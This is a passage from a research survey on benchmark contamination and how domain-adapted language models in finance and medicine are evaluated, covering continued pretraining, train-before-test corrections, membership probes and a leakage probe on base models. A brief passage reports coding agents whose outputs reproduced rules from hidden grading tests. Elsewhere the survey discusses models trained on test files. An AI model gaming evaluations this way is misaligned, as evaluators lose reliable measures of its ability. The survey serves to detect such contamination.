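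Counting documents understates how often a financial fact appears in training text, though. A company usually publishes its annual revenue in a press release, in its annual report and again in the next year's report for comparison, and journalists and analysts quote it in between. Removing duplicate documents leaves these repetitions in place, spread out and worded differently. Models remembered test questions better when the repetitions were spaced evenly during training, and varied wording helped them recall biographies from a name alone. A large company's revenue may therefore be among the easiest facts for a model to retain, while a footnote figure that nobody quoted may not be retained in any usable form.

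13-gram and embedding searches would both need changes to find the source documents for test questions in a corpus of company filings. If a question includes an excerpt from a filing, a 13-gram search will find that filing, but it will also match other years' reports that reuse the same legal and accounting phrases. If the question has no excerpt, it may share no long sequence with the filing. An embedding search could return hundreds of passages about other companies' revenue, and a judge that looks for equivalent tasks would reject the one passage with the right figure because a table of results is not a task. The judge would instead have to check whether a passage contains the answer. Both searches also require access to the corpus, and without it researchers have to test the finished model for memorisation.

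None of these experiments inserted company filings into a training corpus and then asked the model questions based on them. The randomised design that Wei and colleagues used for biographies would work here. Researchers could add some annual reports once, some many times and some not at all, then ask the same questions with and without the report attached. Scores without the report would show how many times a model must see a figure in training before it can recall it. Scores with the report would show whether training on it also inflates the model's apparent reading ability. This second question matters more for most finance benchmarks, and researchers cannot answer it using the biographies or the register entries.

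## Experiments with field text and with practice on the task

Comparing a model's scores before and after continued pretraining is a coarser experiment than planting single facts or questions, but it uses real field text. If the corpus contains no test items or source documents, any gain must come from learning about the field and its language or from practice on the test's task. In several such comparisons in finance and medicine, question-answering exercises changed scores much more than raw field text, which changed them only slightly.

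### Field text with and without exercises

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) trained one copy of LLaMA-7B, a general model, on abstracts of medical papers from PubMed, a second on American court opinions, and a third on a year of news (May 2022 to May 2023) about more than 7,000 stocks. The finance tests were the five public benchmarks that Wu and colleagues had used for BloombergGPT.

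The researchers tested each copy in two ways. In *prompting*, the model answers without any further training. In the other, they first fine-tuned both the original model and the copy on examples of the test tasks. The table gives average scores across the tests in each field.

| Field | Prompted, original | Prompted, after field text | Fine-tuned, original | Fine-tuned, after field text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
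| Medicine | 44.2 | 41.7 | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| Finance | 58.6 | 57.6 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Law | 34.2 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 45.4 |

With prompting, training on field text lowered the average score in medicine and finance. After fine-tuning, the copies trained on field text did better in medicine, finance and law. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model learned about the field but became worse at responding to questions, because professional documents contain few passages that resemble a question and its answer. A separate probe of factual knowledge gave some support to the idea that the model had learned about the field, but the gains were only 0.4 points in medicine and 0.6 in law. The team could not build a probe for finance because too few suitable datasets existed.

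Cheng and colleagues then turned the field text into exercises. A program searched each document for patterns and added about two exercises after it. An exercise might ask for a summary, with the document's title as the answer, or take two sentences from the text joined by "therefore" and ask whether the first implies the second. The researchers also mixed in general instructions, which are example questions and answers on all kinds of subjects.

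| Further training | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw field text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw field text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Field text with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| Field text with exercises and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

In finance, the full recipe beat the original model by 4.8 points, while general instructions without any finance text beat it by 3.6. Adding raw news to the instructions lowered the score slightly. The field text mattered more in medicine, where instructions alone did not help and the full recipe scored four points higher than instructions alone. The averages have no error margins, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

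The largest gain in finance was on ConvFinQA, the benchmark about earnings reports. Training on raw news raised the score from 29.2 to 29.6, and the full recipe raised it to 41.5, close to BloombergGPT's 43.4. A model can therefore come close to that score without a corpus of filings, beyond any that LLaMA's original training text contained. However, the score for finding names of people and organisations in financial text fell from 61.1 to 59.3.

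The paper's main text describes no search for overlap between the training text and the tests. In finance, four of the five benchmarks appeared by 2020, before the first news article in the corpus, so the articles are unlikely to be their source documents. The risk is much greater in medicine, because the questions in PubMedQA, one of the medical tests, come from PubMed abstracts, and the medical corpus also consisted of PubMed abstracts. Yet training on the raw text lowered the PubMedQA score from 59.6 to 52.6, while the full recipe raised it to 63.3. A model may have been trained on a test's source documents and still score lower, if the same training makes it worse at answering questions. An evaluator who looked only for a rise after continued pretraining would miss this exposure, and its effect might appear later, once the model had practised the task.

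Unlike some other studies, *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (2023) reports that further training on raw financial text improved the prompted scores of Pythia, a family of general models, on financial tasks. The prompts included five worked examples of each task, which would help a model that had the knowledge but did not reliably use the right format. The 6.9-billion-parameter version also learned about financial events after 2021. That knowledge is useful in a product, but it would count as exposure in a test of forecasting the same events.

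Studies of the order in which models learn things are consistent with these findings. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) followed medical models during continued pretraining and found that they picked up the field's surface style quickly and its facts more slowly. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested the same facts in several formats at successive points in pretraining. Completing a sentence with the right fact became possible at about 70,000 training steps, choosing the fact from a list at about 99,000, and verifying a statement only in the third stage of pretraining. A model can therefore score low on a multiple-choice test even when it knows facts it could show in another format, and a later rise in its score may come more from learning the format than from learning new facts.

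### Medical models and the models they came from

The most careful comparison of models before and after training on field text comes from medicine. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared each of ten medical language models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to the general model it was built from. They were tested on 14 datasets of medical knowledge, mostly exam questions, and eight datasets based on the clinical notes doctors write about patients.

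Small changes in a prompt, such as how it marks the word "Question", can alter a model's score. Jeong and colleagues therefore searched for the best prompt for each model, trying up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples on questions outside the test. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a difference in score as a win or a loss only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The table gives the share of comparisons with each result.

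| Tests and preparation | Medical model better | Tie | General model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Knowledge, three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Knowledge, both models fine-tuned | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
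| Clinical notes, both models fine-tuned | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The results depended heavily on the method of comparison. When Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and ignored statistical uncertainty, its share of wins on knowledge tests without worked examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. Many developers had based their claims of gains from medical text on comparisons with one or both of these faults.

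Meditron-70B is Llama-2-70B with further pretraining on PubMed articles, abstracts and clinical guidelines, a corpus of 48.1 billion tokens according to *MedLLM* (2026). Without worked examples, Meditron did better than Llama 2 on none of 13 knowledge datasets and worse on five. When Jeong and colleagues forced both models to answer with one of the option letters, Meditron did better on four and worse on three. After they fine-tuned both models, it did better on three of the four datasets that had enough training questions, and tied on the fourth. The medical text had apparently taught Meditron something that the format of the first comparison hid.

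After fine-tuning, the medical models' average gain on knowledge tests was 1.6 percentage points. This is a more useful estimate of the effect of field text than the prompted scores, because both models in each pair had the same practice. The gain did not carry over to clinical notes, where more than nine in ten comparisons were ties. Jeong and colleagues point out that clinical notes differ from journal articles in form, vocabulary and grammar. A corpus can therefore raise scores on a field's exams without helping with the field's everyday documents.

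Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B at first seemed to be exceptions. Without worked examples, Clinical-Camel-70B did better than the general model it was built from on seven of the eight clinical-note datasets, and Med42-v1-70B did better than the same model on six. Their training data included conversations and medical questions with answers, whereas the general model had not been trained to follow instructions. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on the test tasks, both medical models tied with the general one on all eight datasets. Most of their original advantage therefore probably came from practice in answering questions.

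Jeong and colleagues tried to avoid direct overlap by leaving out tests that developers had named in their training material. All three versions of Med42 had trained on the knowledge benchmarks' question sets, and Clinical-Camel had trained on 4,000 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of licensing-exam questions. Leaving out these tests depends on what developers disclose, and the makers of the two OpenBioLLM models disclosed nothing about their corpus. It also doesn't address training on the documents used to create a test. Several medical corpora consisted of PubMed articles, and PubMedQA was one of the four datasets used to measure the 1.6-point gain, so part of that gain may come from training on its source articles. But if the general models had already trained on the same articles, the comparison understates the effect of medical text.

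### Text chosen to resemble the test

Makers of domain corpora collect text by subject, so a domain corpus matches a test only loosely. Some researchers have instead chosen general pretraining text that resembles particular benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that models trained on such text improve. Its method ranks a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a small classifier to recognise the top tenth, and uses the classifier to select 10% of the tokens in the full pool.

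Such selection could also pick out leaked test items. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) examines this risk for a filter that selects text whose vocabulary resembles that of 12 tests. A 13-gram search found matches for fewer than 0.3% of items on nine of the tests. The filter still had an advantage over random selection after the overlapping text was removed from the training pool and, separately, after the affected items were removed from the tests. The paper concludes that contamination cannot explain the gain.

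That conclusion is too strong for semantic duplicates, which 13-gram searches mostly miss. A filter based on a test's vocabulary is especially likely to select reworded versions of its items. The experiment does rule out copied text as the main cause. It also makes it hard to generalise from Spiesberger and colleagues' small fine-tuning runs, which gave a null result for merely similar text, because selection across an entire pretraining corpus can have an effect that a few thousand examples do not.

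### Measuring practice on the task

The exercises that Cheng and colleagues added to their field text are a form of training on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far such practice distorts comparisons between models and proposed a way to correct for it. They studied 56 *base models*, which have been pretrained but not further trained as chatbots. The models date from between 2021 and mid-2024 and are now of historical interest, but the method does not depend on them. The two main tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems.

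They divided the models at November 2023. From about that time, developers' reports began to mention training of this kind. The newer models might also be better simply because they had more computing power, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the following equation to each test:

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r* + ε

- *A* is the model's accuracy, from 0 to 1.
- *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, estimated as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens.
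- *c* is the value of log *C* at which models begin to do better than guessing. Below it, the term with "max" is zero.
- α is the rise in accuracy for each unit of log *C* above *c*.
- *N* is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing power.
- *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on a test with four options.
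- ε is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B, for example, took roughly the same computing power to train. The older model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so *C* is about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The newer one has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³. The equation predicts nearly the same accuracy for both, apart from the effect of θ.

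At equal computing power, newer models led by an estimated 7 percentage points on MMLU (θ = 0.073) and 19 on GSM8K (θ = 0.191). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models for three passes over the same practice material. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. The gap on each test shrank to about half a point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

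Older models gained far more from this practice than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer models had already been trained on similar exercises. Some older models went from guessing to well above chance. Before the practice, Pythia models of every size had looked no better than chance on both tests, and Qwen 1.5 had looked much better than Pythia and Llama 2. Afterwards, all three families reached similar accuracy for a given amount of computing power.

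### Recreating the gap and removing it

Equal scores after fine-tuning could have some other cause, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce the gap between newer and older models using only older ones. They fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger models for one pass through the practice material. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' actual lead. Fine-tuning both groups further on the same material reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

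They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only computing power and accuracy. On GSM8K it was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned copies, it was right 52.5% of the time, so these two measures barely distinguished the fine-tuned older models from the newer ones.

Another experiment changed the form of the test while keeping its content. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually given in *cloze* form, where the model sees no list of options. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable as its choice. In this form, newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the researchers listed the options under each question and asked for a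 letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning all models on the practice material for MMLU reduced these gaps to 1.4 and 0.9 points. Newer models also lost their significant lead on MMLU when it was given in cloze form.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the lead on MMLU probably came from skill with multiple-choice questions and not from memorised test items. The gap that appeared on ARC is not conclusive by itself, because a leaked copy of the test could include the lettered options, and a model might recall the letter more easily than the answer. The gap's later disappearance is stronger evidence, because the older models caught up after practising on other questions, which could not have taught them the answers to ARC.

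The correction worked less well on harder tests. The table gives the gap between newer and older models at equal computing power.

| Test | Gap before practice (points) | Gap after practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
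| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the practice material did not match these tests closely enough, since most of its questions had four options. When they cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. This supports their explanation, but it also makes a leftover gap hard to interpret, because it may reflect either a real difference in ability or poorly matched practice.

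Dividing the models by language gave a similar pattern. Models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than those trained mainly on English, but practice on the task removed nearly all of the difference. The original gap is therefore poor evidence that Chinese text teaches arithmetic. Similarly, a finance corpus could appear to raise scores more than it does if the developers who use one also give their models more practice in answering questions.

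### Later versions of the method

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026; first posted July 2025) applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and checked whether different benchmarks then ranked the models alike. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Fine-tuning raised the average τ over all pairs of benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks then put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%.

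Two of the benchmarks were medical, and their agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.80. None of the benchmarks came from finance. Zhang and colleagues describe the adjusted score as a measure of potential, or what a model can achieve after adaptation, and recommend reporting it beside the ordinary score. They acknowledge that rankings could still disagree because the fine-tuning was incomplete or the tests were noisy.

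Professional fields often lack suitable practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose a method of practice that needs only one question with a known answer. The model practises on that question by reinforcement learning until it has learned the form of the task. It then answers the test questions many times, and the training rewards answers that agree with the majority of its own attempts, without using the correct test answers. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a mathematics test and evaluated them on the other half, the models did about equally well on both halves, so familiarity with the particular questions seems to have contributed little.

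The researchers tested the method on a clinical task in which a model reads a patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results and gives a diagnosis. The score of Gemma-3-1B, a small general-purpose model, rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma, a related medical model with four billion parameters, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Neither model received any new medical text. The method failed on another model when the researchers left out the first step. That model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because giving the same answer each time was enough to earn the reward.

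In mathematics, Wang and Heckel compared a seven-billion-parameter model with versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. The reported scores differed by 27 points on average, and this gap almost vanished after all the models had the same practice. But versions trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a lead. Equal practice can therefore leave some differences in place, and DeepSeek-R1's answers could plausibly have taught those versions new ways of reasoning.

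Giving every model practice on the task would also change what developers gain by preparing for a particular test. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats the choice of final training as a game between developers. It proves that under current benchmarks the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. If evaluators tune every model before testing, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and that equilibrium ranks the models by their underlying quality.

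### How it would work for a finance test

No published experiment has combined this correction with a known finance corpus and a test on company reports, but the design is fairly simple. Suppose a developer has continued pretraining a general model on company filings, and an evaluator wants to know why the resulting finance model does better on questions about annual reports.

1. The evaluator writes practice questions in the same format as the test, with reports attached, about companies that do not appear in the test. Splitting the questions by company matters because a report usually repeats the previous year's figures. The practice reports should ideally be newer than both models' training text, so that neither model has seen them.
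2. The evaluator scores both models on the test as they are.
3. The evaluator fine-tunes both on the practice questions, choosing the training settings separately for each model by its score on a further set of companies.
4. The evaluator scores both again, with and without the reports attached, and also on a second finance test in a different format.

In a hypothetical result, the general model scores 58% and the finance model 70% before practice, and 74% and 78% after it. Practice best explains the eight-point fall in the lead, from 12 points to four, perhaps because the finance model had already learned to give totals in the units the test requires. The remaining four points could come from knowledge of accounting, exposure to the source documents or leaked questions. Testing the models without the reports helps to narrow this down, because practice on other companies teaches the form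 of an answer but not the revenue of a company in the test. A large lead without the reports would suggest that the finance model has memorised figures.

A developer who controls the corpus could separate the causes further. *CORTEX* (2026) describes continuing to pretrain four general models on financial documents whose content does not depend on time. Such text can explain what depreciation is, but it should contain few results for a particular company and year. Comparing a model trained on it with one trained on filings would show how much the filings add beyond general knowledge of finance.

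The equation with θ would be less useful here. An evaluator could replace *N* with a variable for whether the model had trained on a finance corpus, but there are far fewer than 56 available finance models whose computing power and training text are known. Paired comparisons, like those in medicine, don't need the equation because both models share the same first stage of training.

### Access and choice of practice material

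The correction requires fine-tuning the model, which Zhang and colleagues note some commercial providers do not easily allow. Wang and Heckel's version also requires updating the model's weights. Bloomberg never released its model, so outsiders could not have applied either method to it. Anyone who can query a model can put a few worked examples in the prompt, but this is much weaker preparation than fine-tuning. With three examples, Meditron-70B still did no better than Llama 2 on any knowledge test.

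Compute is a smaller obstacle. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, compared with 400 hours for running the tests. Wang and Heckel found that, for a small model, an evaluation with conventional fine-tuning took 32 times as much compute as a direct test, and one with their own method took 6.6 times as much. A company choosing between two finance models could afford either method.

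The choice of practice material is a more serious weakness, because it can change the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of mathematical reasoning, and its accuracy on one test varied by more than 16 points. Practice can also make a model perform worse. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on financial examples reduced a model's financial capability, and that blending the tuned weights with the original ones recovered some of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to reduce the learning rate for several models whose accuracy fell after practice. An evaluator who used the same training settings for every finance model could mistake such a drop for a lack of knowledge. Wang and Heckel's method was much more stable, and majority voting should suit questions with a single numerical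 answer, but not a written analysis of a company.

### Whether the correction removes real ability

A model that can already read a balance sheet is more useful to most buyers than one that could learn to, so a lead that disappears after fine-tuning may still be worth paying for. Practice can also teach the ability that the test is meant to measure. Training on about 600,000 mathematical problems probably teaches a model some mathematics as well as the format of GSM8K. If an older model catches up after this training, its earlier deficit may have been real but easy to correct.

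This objection is weaker for tests of knowledge. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions teaches few of the facts in a medical exam, and the studies of field text found that differences in knowledge remained afterwards. Cheng and colleagues' copies kept leads of 1.0 to 3.4 points after fine-tuning, and the medical models kept an average lead of 1.6 points. In those experiments, the correction revealed an advantage that prompting had hidden. The objection is stronger for tests of skill, such as calculating a ratio from an attached report, because practising the task is nearly the same as training the skill.

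The statistics also don't rule out a real advantage. In a separate analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much a model's date affected its score other than through practice on the task. For GSM8K the estimate was zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a true lead of about six points is compatible with the data. The estimate for MMLU was more precise, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The analysis also assumes that the fine-tuning was long enough for further practice to make no difference. Otherwise, models that began with more practice would still be ahead.

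### What equal scores leave unknown

The correction removes differences in practice from a comparison between models, but it does not measure how inflated their scores are. Two models with equal scores after practice may have very different training text. One may have learned accounting from textbooks while the other memorised the reports behind the test. Or both may have seen the test questions, in which case their scores would be equally inflated and the comparison would not show it.

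Fine-tuning may also change how much contamination inflates scores. It revived the effect of leaked items in the Qwen2.5 experiments but overwrote memorised solutions in experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues. An evaluator who does not know what was in the corpus cannot predict which will happen. A finance model's lead could grow after practice because the model can better use its accounting knowledge, or because it can better retrieve figures from filings in its training data.

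## Probes of models whose training text is secret

When a developer keeps the corpus secret, outsiders can still look for traces of it in the model. Their probes compare how the model handles texts it may have seen in training with how it handles others. Some probes need only the model's written output, while others need the probability it assigns to each token. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial services reveal little or nothing about these probabilities. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow both kinds of probe.

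### Completing a missing part

The simplest probe, which needs only the model's written output, gives the model the first half of a test question and compares its continuation with the real second half. A long exact match is good evidence of exposure if the second half contains details that the first half does not imply, such as an unusual name or number. A mismatch shows little, because models rarely reproduce text they have seen only a few times. Lau and colleagues gave 11 models with known training data the first 50 tokens of various documents and measured how much of the next 50 each model reproduced. The scores only partly separated collections the models had seen from those they had not, and were high mainly for code and other text that follows templates.

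Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, hid one wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it. GPT-4 reproduced the missing option exactly in 57% of MMLU questions, and ChatGPT in 52%. A model cannot usually work out which wrong options a question's author wrote from knowledge of the subject alone. But some options are easy to guess, such as "false, false" when the other three are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", so these percentages are not estimates of how many questions leaked.

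### Unusually high probability

Training on a text makes it more probable to the model. *Membership tests* use this effect to judge whether a text was in the training data. Most start from the loss, which for a text of *T* tokens is

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

A low loss may mean that the model was trained on the text, or only that the text is predictable, like the standard legal warnings in a company filing. Two common corrections are meant to separate these cases. *Min-K%* averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, since an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. The *zlib* test divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, which partly adjusts for repetitive wording.

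Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as an *AUC*, the chance that a test ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Many studies overestimated this accuracy because their seen and unseen texts also differed in date or style. A common design used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as seen texts and pages from after 2023 as unseen ones, so a test could do well by picking up recent names and events. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removed these differences for OLMo 2, an open-data model. For nine kinds of text, the researchers collected unseen examples from the same source as the training data and discarded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-grams with the corpus. They then chose seen examples with similar length and vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A classifier given only the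 words, with no access to the model, could not tell the two groups apart (AUC 0.50).

On these matched texts, the best of 18 tests reached an average AUC of only 0.68. Zlib, one of the simplest, was the best test that needed no labelled examples. Its AUC was 0.59 on pretraining text and 0.78 on text from the middle stage of training, which included curated mathematics problems that were easy to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42. A positive result for a single document is therefore weak evidence, and a high AUC from unmatched texts may reflect their dates more than memorisation.

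### Adding up weak signals

Signs of training on a dataset may be too weak to detect in one item but clear across a thousand. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods that combine evidence across a dataset. Across 25 models, 201 of the 335 outcomes were correct. The most successful method compares a suspect set with a set that the model has certainly not seen. It worked well when both sets were random samples of one corpus. But it wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP, possibly because these questions differ in difficulty or style from the test questions used for comparison. It also missed training on MedQA in all seven medical models, and detected training on MedMCQA, another collection of medical exam questions, in only four of them.

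Lau and colleagues used a context-based probe that does not need token probabilities. If a model has not seen a dataset, a few examples from it help the model predict others, because they reveal the subject and style. If the model has memorised the dataset, the examples add little and may interfere with recall. They had each model predict a token twice, once with excerpts from three similar documents in the prompt and once without, and recorded whether the excerpts corrected a wrong prediction or spoiled a right one. Testing 16 positions in each of 100 documents took 3,200 queries per dataset. The probe separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for zlib and 0.59 for loss.

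The unseen datasets in that experiment were all newer than the models' training data, so date could again explain part of the result. Lau and colleagues reply that a difference in date would not easily explain why relevant excerpts made predictions worse on seen text. Zarzecki and colleagues found a more serious limit. An earlier version of the probe, which uses probabilities, gave nearly the same score to the part of a corpus used for training and the part held back. A positive result can show that a model is familiar with a kind of text, but not that it saw particular items.

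A negative result may mean that a benchmark is clean or that the probe was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number of items *m* that a probe needs:

*m* ≈ (2.486 / (*α* × *e*))²

Here *α* is the share of test items that the model saw, and *e* is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting contamination and a 5% chance of a false alarm. An AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an *e* of about 0.66 if the scores follow a bell curve. On a finance benchmark with 200 questions, a probe with that AUC would reliably detect contamination only if the model had seen at least 27% of the questions. With an AUC of 0.59, the threshold would be about 55%. These figures are rough because the formula's sample sizes proved unreliable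 in all nine settings where Shihab and colleagues had properly matched texts. To estimate *e*, an evaluator also needs items that the model is known to have seen and items it is known not to have seen, which are hard to get for a closed model.

### The published order

Benchmark files list their questions in a fixed and often arbitrary order. A model that was not trained on the file should assign that order no higher probability than any other. Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a test based on this in 2023. The evaluator joins the questions in their published order, calculates the probability of the whole text, and repeats the calculation for many random orders. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being more probable than all of 99 random ones. The test needs token probabilities but no separate set of unseen questions. Since every ordering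 contains the same text, differences in date or style cannot affect the result.

A positive result is strong evidence that the benchmark file was in the training text, provided that the order of the questions is arbitrary. A finance benchmark might list all its questions about one company together. Any model would assign a higher probability to that order than to a random one, because each question helps to predict the company name in the next. The evaluator would have to keep each company's questions together and shuffle only the order of the companies. A negative result does not rule out exposure, because the developer may have shuffled the questions before training, or the training text may have included them one at a time from different web pages.

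### Continuing past the answer

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by a team from Xinxu AI and GAIR, applies another probe to base models. The prompt contains a few solved examples and one test question. The evaluator turns off the signals that normally end the output, so the model keeps writing after its answer, usually in the same question-and-answer format. A program then checks whether any of the new questions match other items in the same test set. No part of those items is in the prompt, so a match is much stronger evidence of contamination than the completion of a half-given question. The probe doesn't need token probabilities, but the evaluator must be able to control when the model stops.

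The team tested four base models with downloadable parameters on 20 benchmarks. The newest was ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which the Chinese company Baidu released on November 5, 2026. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) presents the model as a starting point for adaptation to particular fields and says that Baidu trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) that the model outperformed others of similar size in Baidu's own evaluation. The rivals named in the report were DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, the other three models the team tested.

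The matching rule counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in one generated item. It ignored differences in capitals and spacing but did not allow paraphrases. For coding tasks, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own reference program, and a different working program did not count. For the arithmetic test GSM8K, the final number was enough.

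The team then calculated a *floor score* for each benchmark, which it calls an Anti-Hack score, by marking every leaked item wrong without changing the total number of items. The table shows leakage on four of the 20 benchmarks and average scores across all of them. HumanEval tests Python programming, OpenBookQA tests elementary science, and GPQA-Main tests graduate-level science.

| Model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | GPQA-Main leaked | Average score | Average floor score |
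|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from first to last. After answering one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in their published order, including a comment that misspells "example" as "examble". In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the benchmark's completely. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the test files. The results do not show whether Baidu included the files on purpose or failed to filter out copies from the web, and its release page describes the corpus only in general terms.

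The matching rule makes some of the scores misleading. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other. Each of the four models matched between 12% and 15% of its items, which the team does not regard as evidence of leakage. The average floor scores still count these items as wrong, which accounts for more than a third of the small losses by DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base. The rule can also miss leakage. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but has different reference programs. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem statements but reproduced the reference program as well for only 6.1%, so its score fell only from 84.76 to 78.66. If matching the question alone counted as leakage, the model's average floor score would be 60.93, but it came last under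 every version of the rule.

The team acknowledges that a benchmark with no matches may still have leaked. The model may have seen the items too few times to recite them, or may recite them only when prompted differently.

The team also repeated two studies of coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks with software tools. When the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks changed slightly, the success rate of Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. On another benchmark, an automatic judge found 9 of 63 tasks in which Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included rules that were in the hidden grading tests but not in its instructions. It found one such task for the model's predecessor. The drop on changed tasks could have other causes, such as greater difficulty, but the presence of hidden rules in the output suggests exposure to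 the tests themselves.

### From leaked items to inflation

The floor score gives an upper limit on inflation if the probe found every leaked item. The clean subset, here the items that the probe did not flag, allows a more realistic estimate. If *S* is the reported score, *F* the floor score and *λ* the leaked share of the items, then

maximum inflation = *S* − *F*

accuracy on the clean subset = *F* / (1 − *λ*)

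estimated inflation = *S* − *F* / (1 − *λ*)

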